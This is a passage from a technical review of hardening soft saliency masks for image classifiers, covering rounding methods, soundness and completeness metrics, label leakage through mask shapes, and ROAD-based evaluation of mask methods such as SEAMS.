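Methods that fix the area cannot round one pixel at a time, because every change would break the budget. They have to raise one probability and lower another by the same amount ε, and along such a trade G is a quadratic function of ε. Dughmi derives the coefficient of ε² for pixels i and j as the average, over the other visible pixels S, of

v(S with i) + v(S with j) − v(S with both) − v(S)

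If this is zero or positive, the curve is straight or bends upwards, so one end of the trade is at least as good as the middle. The coefficient is never negative for submodular functions, in which an element never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Two redundant dogs are an example, with a coefficient of 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. Pipage rounding repeats such trades until every value is 0 or 1. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) states a randomised version that takes only the probabilities and the size limit as input. Its sets never exceed the limit, and for a submodular function their expected value is at least G(p).

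If a classifier recognizes a bicycle only when both wheels are visible, its score is not submodular, since the coefficient is 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. With a budget of one wheel and a 0.5 probability of showing each wheel, the expected score is 0.25, but every hard mask within the budget scores 0. All of the 0.25 comes from draws that show both wheels and so exceed the budget. An image classifier can easily behave like this, since it may need several parts at once.

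*Multinoulli Extension* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes lossless rounding of the multilinear extension of non-submodular functions as an open problem. Its relaxation avoids this problem by drawing only sets that respect the limits. The expected score is therefore an average over allowed sets, at least one of which must score as high as the average. In the bicycle example, the expected score would correctly be 0.

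Even without a budget, gradient ascent may find only a local optimum, because the multilinear extension is in general neither concave nor convex, as *Submodular Function Maximization via the Multilinear Relaxation and Contention Resolution Schemes* (2011) points out. Suppose the penalty for keeping each wheel is 0.3. Keeping both gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. But if both probabilities start at 0.2, raising one increases the expected score at a rate of only 0.2, less than the penalty. Gradient ascent therefore lowers both to 0, leaving the mask empty. This mask is already hard, so hardening it loses nothing, but it was already missing the bicycle.

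Sampling noise is the practical obstacle. An exact average over 196 patches would need 2¹⁹⁶ runs of the classifier, so methods estimate it from a few random masks. Suppose a patch changes the average score by 0.01 and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for values between 0 and 1. Estimating the change with a standard error of 0.005 takes 20,000 independent masks with the patch and 20,000 without it. Rounding all 196 patches this way would take nearly eight million runs. Reusing the same masks for both cases can reduce this number, but the decision about a weak patch may still depend on chance.

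The gradients are noisy too. A draw of 0 or 1 does not change smoothly with its probability, so the optimiser must estimate the derivative indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe two common estimators. Policy gradients, from reinforcement learning, have a large variance, and the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces each hard draw with a smooth approximation, gives biased gradients.

### Blended images as unfamiliar input

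Saturation concerns how strongly a faded region counts. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) also object to intermediate values because blended images lie far from natural ones, and a classifier may assign them to an entirely different class. Similarly, they note, a person half-blended into a hallway looks to a human more like a ghost than like someone who is 50% present. Their algorithm therefore pushes mask values towards 0 and 1 as it runs.

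If the objection is right, the soft score is unreliable but not necessarily too high. Hardening may raise the kept score if the blend confuses the classifier. For necessity, the inverted mask may lower the score only because it makes the image look strange. The prediction can then return once the remaining pixels are fully visible.

The problem is probably worse when an image is blended with a second photograph than when it is blended with a grey fill. Sagemüller and Verdier support this point with an analogy and do not measure how far blends lie from natural images. Sampled masks have the problem too. If each pixel is visible with probability 0.5, independently of its neighbours, every draw covers the object in scattered holes. A hard mask in one piece avoids both the blending and the holes, although its sharp edge may itself act as evidence.

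### Ranking, borders and faint evidence

A hard mask also discards the order of the pixels it keeps. A soft mask with values of 1, 0.9 and 0.6 seems to show which region matters most, but after hardening all three values are 1. This loss may be small, because the soft mask doesn't always preserve the ranking either. If the four regions in the example have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sufficiency objective still sets all four mask values to 0.4 for any λ between 0 and 1, so the ranking is lost before hardening. A top-1 cut then has to break the tie arbitrarily, and the region it keeps may score as high as 0.4 or as low as 0.1.

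Miglani and colleagues found indirect evidence that pixel rankings are worse where the model's response is saturated. They split integrated gradients at the point where 90% of the score's change had occurred and ranked pixels with each part separately. They then removed pixels from the top of each ranking down and from the bottom up, and measured the area between the two score curves, which is larger for a better ranking. For Inception-v3, this area was 0.284 with gradients from before the split and 0.157 with gradients from after it. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 showed the same pattern. The study used gradient maps rather than optimised masks, but a mask optimiser relies on the same kind of derivative, so the order of two mask values well inside the saturated range may mean little.

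Soft borders come largely from the smoothness requirement. Dabkowski and Gal found that the large total variation penalty needed to optimise a mask directly for each image left the masks blurry and imprecise. Their trained network's masks are less blurry, but still soft because the network produces them at a quarter of the image's resolution and enlarges them by interpolation.

If a disc's mask value m falls evenly from 1 at a radius of 25 pixels to 0 at a radius of 35, a threshold of 0.9 keeps about 2,120 pixels, 0.5 keeps 2,830 and 0.1 keeps 3,630. The soft area is about 2,850, so a threshold of 0.5 barely changes the size, but it can still change the evidence. If the evidence is spread evenly and each pixel supplies a fraction min(1, 2.5m) of its evidence, the soft disc supplies as much as 3,430 fully visible pixels, and the disc thresholded at 0.5 supplies 17% less.

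SEAMS should lose less here because its masks have narrow borders, but even a narrow border can be large relative to a small region. A band two pixels wide around a disc of 850 pixels, roughly the budget that SEAMS reached for a class probability, contains about 200 pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues also claim sufficiency only "within the optimization composite", so the claim does not automatically extend to a hardened mask or another fill.

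Evidence can also lie far from any border, in pixels whose mask values are too low for any usual threshold to keep. Suppose 10 of 196 patches have a value of 0.9 and the other 186 have a value of 0.1. With equal weights and the early response, the 186 faint patches supply as much evidence as 46.5 fully visible ones, so a threshold of 0.5 discards 82% of the total. Real backgrounds usually matter less than the object, but small contributions from many patches can still add up. Adversarial masks are the extreme case for necessity. If changing each pixel by 3% destroys the prediction, a threshold of 0.5 leaves the mask empty, so nothing is removed and the prediction returns.

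*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that learns to divide an image into parts and makes predictions from each part separately. With soft masks, regions with low mask values still passed a weak signal to the prediction. On chest X-rays, the part that best predicted a finding at least partly overlapped the area marked by radiologists in 28% of cases on average with soft masks and in 56% with hard ones. The figure was 76% when the network used hard masks for its predictions and soft ones for its gradients.

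This network learned its masks and predictions together, so it could adapt to information that leaked through the masks. A frozen classifier cannot adapt, but an optimiser can still place faint mask values where the classifier responds to them. The effect also varied with the measure. On photographs of faces, soft masks did as well as the mixed scheme at keeping each part's information specific to that part.

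### When a better soft solution gives a worse set

A recent result from another task shows that lowering the soft loss further does not necessarily help. In *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026) choose a small, varied set of images from a large collection so that every category is well represented. They solve a continuous version of the problem, round the solution to a set, and improve the set by swapping images.

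On all six test cases from VisDrone, a collection of drone footage, an accelerated solver reached a better continuous score than a standard one. After rounding, its set was better in one case, equal in two and worse in three. The differences were small. In one of the two settings, switching to the accelerated solver improved the mean continuous score from −1.175 to −1.173 but lowered the mean score of the rounded sets from −5.001 to −5.007.

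On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the accelerated solver did slightly better than the standard solver both before and after rounding. Its set scored −14.139, compared with −14.150 for the standard solver. But greedy selection, which adds one image at a time and uses no continuous relaxation, scored higher than both, at −13.973. The relaxation was useful on VisDrone, where both solvers beat greedy selection with swaps in all six cases.

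The objective and rounding rule both differ from those used for image masks, so the size of these effects cannot be used to estimate the effect on saliency masks. The mechanism could be the same, because an optimiser may improve the soft score in ways that rounding cannot preserve. Xu and colleagues guard against this by scoring the rounded set and the greedy set on the original discrete objective and returning the better one. The equivalent for masks is to compare candidate regions by their sufficiency and necessity errors after hardening, rather than by the loss of the soft masks they came from.

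## When the shape of the mask is itself evidence for a label

Running the classifier on a hardened region shows whether the prediction stays the same, but it doesn't prove that the visible pixels caused it. Gupta and colleagues point out that the positions of the grey pixels can also carry a signal. A classifier may respond to the outline of the hidden area as well as to the visible pixels.

Gupta and colleagues looked for masks that support a wrong label. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled a ship and a bird correctly with a probability of at least 0.99. It gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird a probability of at most 0.00001. The researchers then optimised a mask for each wrong label, with a total variation penalty, and measured that label's insertion AUC over a grey fill. The AUC was about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for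 "frog", compared with about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird".

An AUC of 0.71 is an average over all region sizes, and no probability exceeds 1, so the probability of "frog" must have been above 0.5 for at least 42% of the sizes. Someone given one of those regions could easily conclude that the network had detected a frog in the photograph.

A mask for the wrong label can raise that label's score through its shape, or by hiding everything that looks like a bird and leaving a patch that happens to resemble a frog. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Either way, a high score for the masked image is poor evidence of what caused the prediction for the full image.

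### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues apply both ideas to saliency maps. Let p(a) be the probability of label a for the full image, and let g(a) be the insertion AUC for a when the pixels are ranked by the mask made for a. A mask is α-complete if g(a) ≥ α · p(a), and β-sound if g(a) ≤ p(a)/β. The corresponding scores are

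completeness = min(1, max(g(a), ε₁) / p(a))

soundness = min(1, max(p(a), ε₂) / g(a))

The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with negligible probabilities. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest score over the labels, then average these minimums over all images. The ordinary insertion test rewards the highest possible g(a) for the predicted label, whereas these scores require g(a) to be close to p(a) for every label.

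The choice of ε₂ strongly affects soundness for very improbable labels. The frog mask has a soundness of 0.14 if ε₂ is 0.1, but only 0.0014 if ε₂ is 0.001. Gupta and colleagues use 0.1 in some experiments and 0.001 in others, so soundness scores from the two groups are not directly comparable.

Their worked example is an ImageNet photograph for which the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They set both constants to zero, consider only these two labels, and compare two versions of their own method with the trained masking network of Phang and colleagues.

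| Mask | AUC, "desk" | AUC, "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger smoothing (TV weight 0.01) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weaker smoothing (TV weight 0.001) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The weakly smoothed mask is the best explanation of "desk" if judged by the insertion test alone. But the same method produces a mask that overstates the classifier's probability for "desktop computer" by more than a factor of two. The stronger smoothing lowers the AUC for "desk" by 0.05 and removes nearly all of this overstatement.

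### The price of soundness

The method is a preservation game that, unusually, replaces hidden pixels with those of a randomly chosen training image. The kept pixels therefore have to support the label against competing content. The program minimises −log K(m) plus penalties for area and total variation, averaging the loss over ten such images at each of 2,000 steps. By default, it learns a 56 × 56 mask and enlarges it fourfold.

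Gupta and colleagues tested it in 2022 on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50. All scores come from top-k cuts of the masks with grey as the fill, even where the optimiser used another fill.

| Map | Insertion AUC | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default method | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full-resolution mask, no enlargement | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
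| TV weight reduced to 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Grey fill during optimisation | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| iGOS++ | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random values | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Removing the enlargement or weakening the smoothing raises the insertion AUC but sharply lowers soundness. Researchers had justified both techniques mainly because they make the masks look cleaner. Their effect on soundness is a reason to use them that does not depend on human taste, since it is harder to build a smooth mask for a label the classifier rejects.

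Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as small, which is true on Imagenette but less so in their ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-18. Adding both smoothing and enlargement there lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71 and raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75. Smoothing alone gave a completeness of 0.76 and a soundness of 0.70, and enlargement alone gave 0.87 and 0.38. Smoothing also does not fully solve the problem, since the frog mask was made with it.

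A method can get a high soundness score without explaining anything. Random values score 0.69, better than the default method without enlargement, because a random ranking does not tend to favour a wrong label. Phang and colleagues' network returns the same mask for every label, so it never produces one meant to support an unlikely label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall. They therefore also report the lowest completeness among the labels other than the top prediction, a measure on which methods that reuse a single mask do badly.

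Photographs with several objects are a harder case. Gupta and colleagues show images of elephants and zebras in which the classifier is confident of only one animal, and their method finds a sensible mask for each animal. If the zebra mask raises the probability of "zebra" far above its original value, the mask counts as unsound even though the image contains a zebra. Gupta and colleagues leave open the extension to images with several correct labels.

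### Why smoothness helps in a linear model

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness constraint can improve soundness for a linear classifier, which predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of a sum of contributions wᵢxᵢ. Hidden coordinates are set to 0. Suppose the contributions are

3, −2, 3, −2, 3, −2

If six coordinates contribute 3 and −2 alternately to a score, the contributions add up to 3 and the prediction is +1. But a mask that keeps the three negative contributions and one positive one adds up to −3, so it appears to prove the label −1. If the mask must keep exactly four consecutive coordinates, every possible choice adds up to 2, and no mask supports the wrong label. A mask of three consecutive coordinates still can, because (−2, 3, −2) adds up to −1.

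The theorem generalises this example to d coordinates in random order. Let y be the predicted label, and let the input and the weights both have length 1, with no coordinate larger than a constant divided by √d. Let γ be the margin, a lower bound on the total of the contributions in favour of y.

- An interval whose length is at least of order log(1/δ)/γ² supports y with probability at least 1 − δ.
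- With probability at least 1 − δ, no interval of a given length supports the opposite label, provided that this length is at least of order log(d/δ)/γ².

After the shuffle, the coordinates in any interval are a random sample of all of them. The contributions in favour of y, multiplied by d, have a mean of at least γ and are bounded. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that a sample of L of them has a negative sum is at most exp(−cγ²L) for some constant c. There are at most d² intervals, so the probability that any of them supports the wrong label is at most d² exp(−cγ²L). The logarithm of d in the second length offsets the factor of d².

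The theorem concerns which coordinates a mask keeps. It does not account for evidence in the mask's shape, because a coordinate set to 0 adds nothing to a linear sum, wherever it is. The shuffle also spreads the evidence for both labels evenly, but a photograph can have all its evidence for a second label in one compact region, as with the zebra. The result makes it plausible that smoothing helps for images but does not prove it.

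### Networks that encode the label in the mask

The risk is greater when one network produces the mask and a second learns to classify the masked images. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained such a pair to show as little of the image as possible while keeping the label predictable. They noticed that this goal has a trivial solution. With two classes, the first network can hide everything for one class and reveal a single arbitrary pixel for the other, so the second network can predict the label from the mask alone.

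To encourage masks whose shape reveals the label, Zhmoginov and colleagues added four solid rectangles to images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The masks often revealed rectangles and avoided the digit, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate. When they uncovered another rectangular patch at random, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Showing more of the image should not remove information about the digit, so the classifier must have relied on the pattern of the mask.

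The second example is counting the digits in photographs of house numbers. Some of the trained masks hid the digits and showed the surroundings, and the hidden area grew with the number of digits. The size of the mask alone predicted the count with 59% accuracy, only three percentage points below the classifier given the masked image.

Uncovering random patches during training largely fixed both cases. In the rectangle experiment, the masks moved to the digits and accuracy stayed above 93% with the patches present. A mask network that sees only a small neighbourhood at a time is also less able to encode the label, because it cannot first work out the label of the whole image.

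Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in L2X, a method that trains both networks together. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing the second network only one pixel per image. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixel positions, and ten are enough to assign a different position to each digit. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution for joint methods that penalise the number of features reveals at most one feature.

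They detect the code with a separate evaluator, which learns from images in which each pixel stays visible with probability one half, independently of the image. These random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixel values. When it saw only the single pixel L2X selected in each image, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing. When they trained the mask network against a classifier that had also learned from random masks, the classifier's accuracy was 93.8% and the evaluator's was 86.7%, and the masks now followed the strokes of the digits.

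Joint training can also hide a feature that decides which other features matter. For example, an abnormal troponin value, a sign of heart injury, might make cardiac imaging the best predictor of whether a hospital patient dies, while a normal value might make a chest X-ray the best predictor. If the mask shows the imaging result, the second network can infer that troponin was abnormal, so the mask can leave troponin out. In synthetic data of this form, L2X selected the deciding feature in only 24 to 62% of cases, whereas the version with the separately trained classifier always selected it.

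A frozen classifier cannot learn new associations between mask shapes and labels. This protects Dabkowski and Gal's masking network and the methods that optimise one mask per image, because they keep the classifier frozen. But the classifier may already associate certain shapes with certain labels, and an optimiser can find those shapes.

It can also be misled by what a mask leaves out. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give the example of a discharge note that reads "pt denies chest pain". Masking "denies" might make a patient's 55% risk of returning to hospital appear to be 80%. They tested seven methods that explain one chosen class, using heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes. When the chosen class was the true label, many of the methods made it more likely with a subset of the features than with the full input. Errors in the evaluating model explain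 part of this excess, but it was smaller for methods that compare the probabilities of all labels before and after masking. On average, these methods cannot leak the true label.

The preservation game has the same weakness, because a mask can score well by hiding evidence for other labels. Hardening the mask does not remove this weakness, since the choice of pixels is itself misleading. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding through conditional dependence, which covers cases where the selection still helps predict the label after one knows the selected values.

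### What hardening removes and what it adds

Hardening the mask removes one channel of information, the weak signal from faded pixels. Aniraj and colleagues measured the effect of this signal on chest X-rays in a jointly trained network, and Zhmoginov and colleagues used masks of zeros and ones to block it. Drawing hard masks at random blocks it only partly. When each pixel has a low probability of being kept, a few scattered pixels remain visible, and Zhmoginov and colleagues note that both these pixels and their low density can inform the classifier.

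A mask still has a shape after it is made discrete, and that shape has more than enough capacity to encode a label. A hard mask over 196 patches can carry up to 196 bits, and identifying one of 1,000 labels takes about ten.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much information about the label real masks carry. They turned gradient-based maps for CIFAR-10 into hard masks and trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Much of this information may come from the object's outline, which such maps tend to follow. The experiment shows that a new network can learn to use the information in a mask, but not how much a frozen classifier uses it.

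Rong and colleagues also show when this information enters the masked image. Write C for the class, M for the hard mask, x′ for the masked image and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is what the masked image reveals about the class once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals alone, and the third is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the hidden pixels have a distinctive constant colour, one can read the mask off the masked image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. Suppose the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. Hiding the object in black removes all its pixels, but the position of the black patch still shows which side the object is on.

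Hardening a mask over a constant fill makes it easier to recover from the masked image. With a soft mask over a grey fill of 128, a brightness of 150 could be an untouched pixel or a pixel of brightness 172 at a mask value of 0.5. After hardening, every hidden pixel is exactly 128. A fill that blends in with its surroundings makes the mask harder to recover, and Rong and colleagues built their ROAD test on such a fill. Recent work still guards against the leak this way. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores alongside the standard tests. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead uses masks that don't depend on the image or the class. This suits a benchmark, but a region offered as an explanation has to depend on the image.

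*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) provides evidence that a frozen classifier responds to mask shapes. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16 × 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. They compared a grey fill with their own technique, layer masking, which applies the mask at each layer of the network so that hidden areas have little influence.

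| Order of removal | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches first | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important patches first | 0.374 | 0.484 |

When removed patches are filled with grey, removing random patches does more damage than removing the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches resemble a maze or a crossword, both ImageNet labels, while the important patches form a connected area. With layer masking, removing the most important patches does more damage, as expected. A hard mask made of scattered pixels may therefore fail a sufficiency test because of its pattern, even if it keeps the right evidence.

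They also hid whole objects along their exact outlines. As a control, they cut each mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally, which keeps the hidden area the same but destroys the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey fills lowered the accuracy much less, relative to this control, than layer masking did. A hole shaped like sunglasses apparently still suggests sunglasses to the network. In a necessity test, the score would then stay high after the object was removed, and the region would seem unnecessary. The colour of the fill contributes, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The colour can also cause the opposite error. With a black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Training with grey patches made the network more robust to missing areas, but it still relied on the mask's shape for some classes.

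The effect of the sharp edge alone is less certain. If a soft border takes ten pixels to pass from the image to a fill 100 brightness levels away, the brightness changes by about ten levels per pixel. Hardening the mask replaces this with a single step of 100. Balasubramanian and Feizi show unusually strong activations along the edge of a masked square and hypothesize that the abrupt change triggers filters that detect edges, but they do not measure how much such edges change the predicted label. Gupta and colleagues report scores only for the hard cuts, not for the soft masks, so their results cannot settle the question either.

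## Measured faithfulness of hardened masks

To measure what hardening costs, one has to score the same mask twice, once soft and once hard. Let m be a finished soft mask and h the hard mask that a threshold or another rule produces from it. With the kept score K, the removed score R and the area A as before, the hardening loss has three parts:

- sufficiency lost: K(m) − K(h)
- necessity lost: R(h) − R(m)
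- area added: A(h) − A(m)

### What a direct test holds fixed

The classifier has to run on four composite images, all with the same fill. If the fill is random, each pair of scores should use the same draws. The mask's area has to be reported with the scores, because a permissive threshold can raise K(h) by showing more of the image. Choosing the threshold so that the hard mask has the same area as the soft mask removes most of that advantage. Scoring a random region of the same size and a similar shape would show how much of the score any such region could get.

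The average loss from hardening can be small even when the scores of individual images change a lot. If hardening lowers the kept score by 0.3 on half the images and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, the mean loss is zero, although no hard region scores the same as its soft mask. A useful report would therefore also include the spread of these changes, or the share of images on which the two scores differ by more than a fixed tolerance.

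Comparisons of this kind appear to be rare. One of the closest is in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries* (2018), which compares the soft masks of Fong and Vedaldi with thresholded versions of the same masks. It blurs each image according to the mask and measures how far the score of the true class drops. It uses the same type of blur for both masks, so the test isolates hardening better than most. But the drop measures only necessity. The threshold also varies from image to image, so that the hard mask is as large as a mask from the paper's own method. Because the soft mask doesn't determine the hard mask's size, a change in area can add to the effect of hardening or offset it.

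Fong and Vedaldi scored hardened masks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They blurred each learned mask a little more, thresholded it at levels from 0 to 0.95, and hid the resulting region with a constant colour, noise or blur. With all three fills, the class score fell quickly as the hidden region grew. The optimiser had not used all of these fills, so the result is good evidence that the masks find regions that matter. It is weaker evidence about hardening, because the extra blurring changed the masks before thresholding and some of the fall would occur with any growing region.

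The bounding-box deletion test departs further from the soft mask than thresholding alone, because it hides a whole rectangle around the thresholded region. It also reports the smallest box that achieves enough suppression at any of eleven thresholds, in effect choosing the threshold after running the classifier. Someone who always thresholds the mask at 0.5 should expect larger boxes or less suppression.

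A quicker check is to measure how close the soft mask already is to a hard one. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) uses the entropy of the mask values, which is zero when every value is 0 or 1 and highest when every value is 0.5. Its masks had an average entropy of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for masks that depend on a single classifier. When entropy is low, hardening changes the composite image only slightly, but the score can still change a lot. For example, a threshold of 0.5 would set every value to 0 in an adversarial mask with a value of 0.03 everywhere, even though that mask's entropy is only 0.13, out of a maximum of 0.69 (in natural logarithms).

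### Top-k cuts under ROAD

Most benchmarks, including the one by Gupta and colleagues, score only top-k cuts of a mask. They measure how good the hardened ranking is, but not whether the soft mask did better or worse.

The ROAD ("remove and debias") test of Rong and colleagues is a careful version of this approach that fills hidden pixels to blend in with their surroundings. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, describe a version in which each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the hidden pixel gets 80 + 20 = 100 before noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the program solves for all of them together.

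ROAD fills in only missing pixels. A pixel with a mask value of 0.7 is still partly present, so ROAD has no fill for the other 30%. It can therefore score the hardened mask h but not the soft mask m, and a direct test needs a different fill.

Trędowicz and colleagues report ROAD scores on ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly, for three methods that optimise masks: SEAMS, iGOS++ and extremal perturbations. For SEAMS, they run the optimisation three times per image, for 500 steps each time, and take the median of the three masks at every pixel. The table gives the average probability of the target class, in per cent, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The last two columns average over cuts from 10 to 90% of the pixels. Integrated Gradients, DAVE and LeGrad do not optimise a mask.

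| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first | Highest-ranked pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |

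SEAMS has a large lead when only the top 10% of pixels stay visible. The lead shrinks at 20%, and Integrated Gradients beats SEAMS in the average over all cuts. When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, iGOS++ and LeGrad do clearly better than SEAMS. The two mask methods, SEAMS and iGOS++, show the same pattern on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16. With the top 10% of pixels visible, SEAMS scores 76.3 and iGOS++ scores 45.1. For removal, where lower is better, SEAMS scores 39.2 and iGOS++ scores 27.9.

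The objectives explain much of this. SEAMS optimises only for sufficiency, while iGOS++ also has a necessity term in its loss. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS needs to mark only one or a few of them, and Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen scenes in which it does something similar.

The average SEAMS score of 74.2 has a standard deviation of 24.4 points across images, so it is a weak guide to how any one region will perform. The advantage of SEAMS is less certain outside ImageNet. On retinal photographs of premature infants, with a mean-colour fill, SEAMS scored 65.9 and SmoothGrad, a gradient method, scored 62.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

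### How much a random mask scores

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the natural assumption that an uninformative 10% of the pixels would score close to zero, using 100 images and ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer.

| Pixels kept | Score at 10% | Score at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SEAMS | 58.8 | 81.3 |
| Scattered at random | 51.6 | 66.1 |
| Chosen by Integrated Gradients | 28.3 | 74.9 |
| A box in the centre | 13.5 | 33.7 |

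Randomly scattered pixels score 51.6, only seven points less than SEAMS, because they are spread evenly enough for the interpolation used as fill to rebuild a rough copy of the whole photograph. The classifier therefore receives information about much more than 10% of the image. With a compact box, most of the picture has no nearby pixels to interpolate from.

ROAD is therefore biased towards scattered regions over compact ones when few pixels remain. Extremal perturbations are smooth by construction, so part of their low score of 23.7 may come from this bias rather than from poor choices of evidence. SEAMS could benefit from the bias if its top 10% includes many isolated pixels. The comparison is still informative, but we can't attribute the whole 50-point gap to faithfulness. The bias is also awkward in a test of hardened masks, since users usually want a region in one piece.

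Another check supports SEAMS more strongly. Trędowicz and colleagues scored the masks optimised on ViT-S/16 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. With 10% of the pixels, the average probability was 53.6, compared with 43.9 for random pixels and 28.1 for Integrated Gradients. A pattern that depended only on quirks of ViT-S/16 would probably not transfer this well.

### When the cut is larger than the mask

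Selecting the top 10% of pixels includes far more than a sparse SEAMS mask marks, so the optimiser had almost hidden most of the selected pixels.

The order of these pixels has little to do with the evidence they carry. If two pixels each differ from their fill by 100 brightness levels, mask values of 0.001 and 0.002 change the composite by 0.1 and 0.2 levels. Swapping the two values barely affects the loss, so the optimization has almost no gradient for ranking the more useful pixel higher. Early in the run, the same pixels might have had values of 0.2 and 0.4, and swapping those would have made a difference to the loss.

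Trędowicz and colleagues explain the lower scores of longer runs this way. The table adds the run lengths in between and two more scores.

| Optimisation steps | Top 10% kept, ROAD | Top 20% kept, ROAD | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first, mean-colour fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |
| 200 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| 500 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 68.3 |

The 10% score does not change over the first 200 steps and then falls by 6.5 points. The explanation is plausible but seems incomplete, because the score in the last column also depends on how the mask ranks its faint pixels, yet it is higher after 500 steps than after 50. The two tests use different fills, so the layout of the faint pixels may matter as well as their order.

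In either case, the fall from 79.6 to 73.1 is not the hardening loss K(m) − K(h). The soft mask may have improved at its task of preserving the output with as little area as possible. Thresholding each mask at its own area would test the region the optimiser selected.

### Stability of soft and hard masks

Hardening could also make an explanation less repeatable if small differences between runs change which pixels pass the threshold. Trędowicz and colleagues optimised masks for the class probability from five random seeds on ViT-S/16. The soft masks had an average correlation of 0.84. After thresholding at 0.5, their average overlap (the number of pixels marked by both masks divided by the number marked by either) was 0.62.

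The 0.22 difference between the correlation and the overlap does not measure how much agreement was lost in hardening, because the two are on different scales. The correlation is calculated over every pixel, while the overlap excludes pixels that neither mask marks, so each disagreement is measured against a small total.

One can estimate how much of the gap comes from the change of measure alone. Let two hard masks each mark a share p of the image, and let s be the fraction of one mask's pixels that the other also marks. Then

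overlap = s / (2 − s)

correlation = (s − p) / (1 − p)

An overlap of 0.617 corresponds to s = 0.763. If each mask marks 2% of the image, the correlation between the two hard masks is (0.763 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.76, compared with about 0.84 for the soft masks. Comparing correlations removes roughly two thirds of the apparent loss. This is only an estimate, because it applies a formula for one pair of equal-sized masks to an average over many pairs.

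No single rule converts the correlation between soft masks into overlap. Masks from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny have a correlation of 0.27 and an overlap of 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues also compared a trained network's masks with those from the same network after its weights were randomised, and found a correlation of 0.28 but an overlap of only 0.04. Determining how the threshold affects stability would require using the same measure before and after thresholding.

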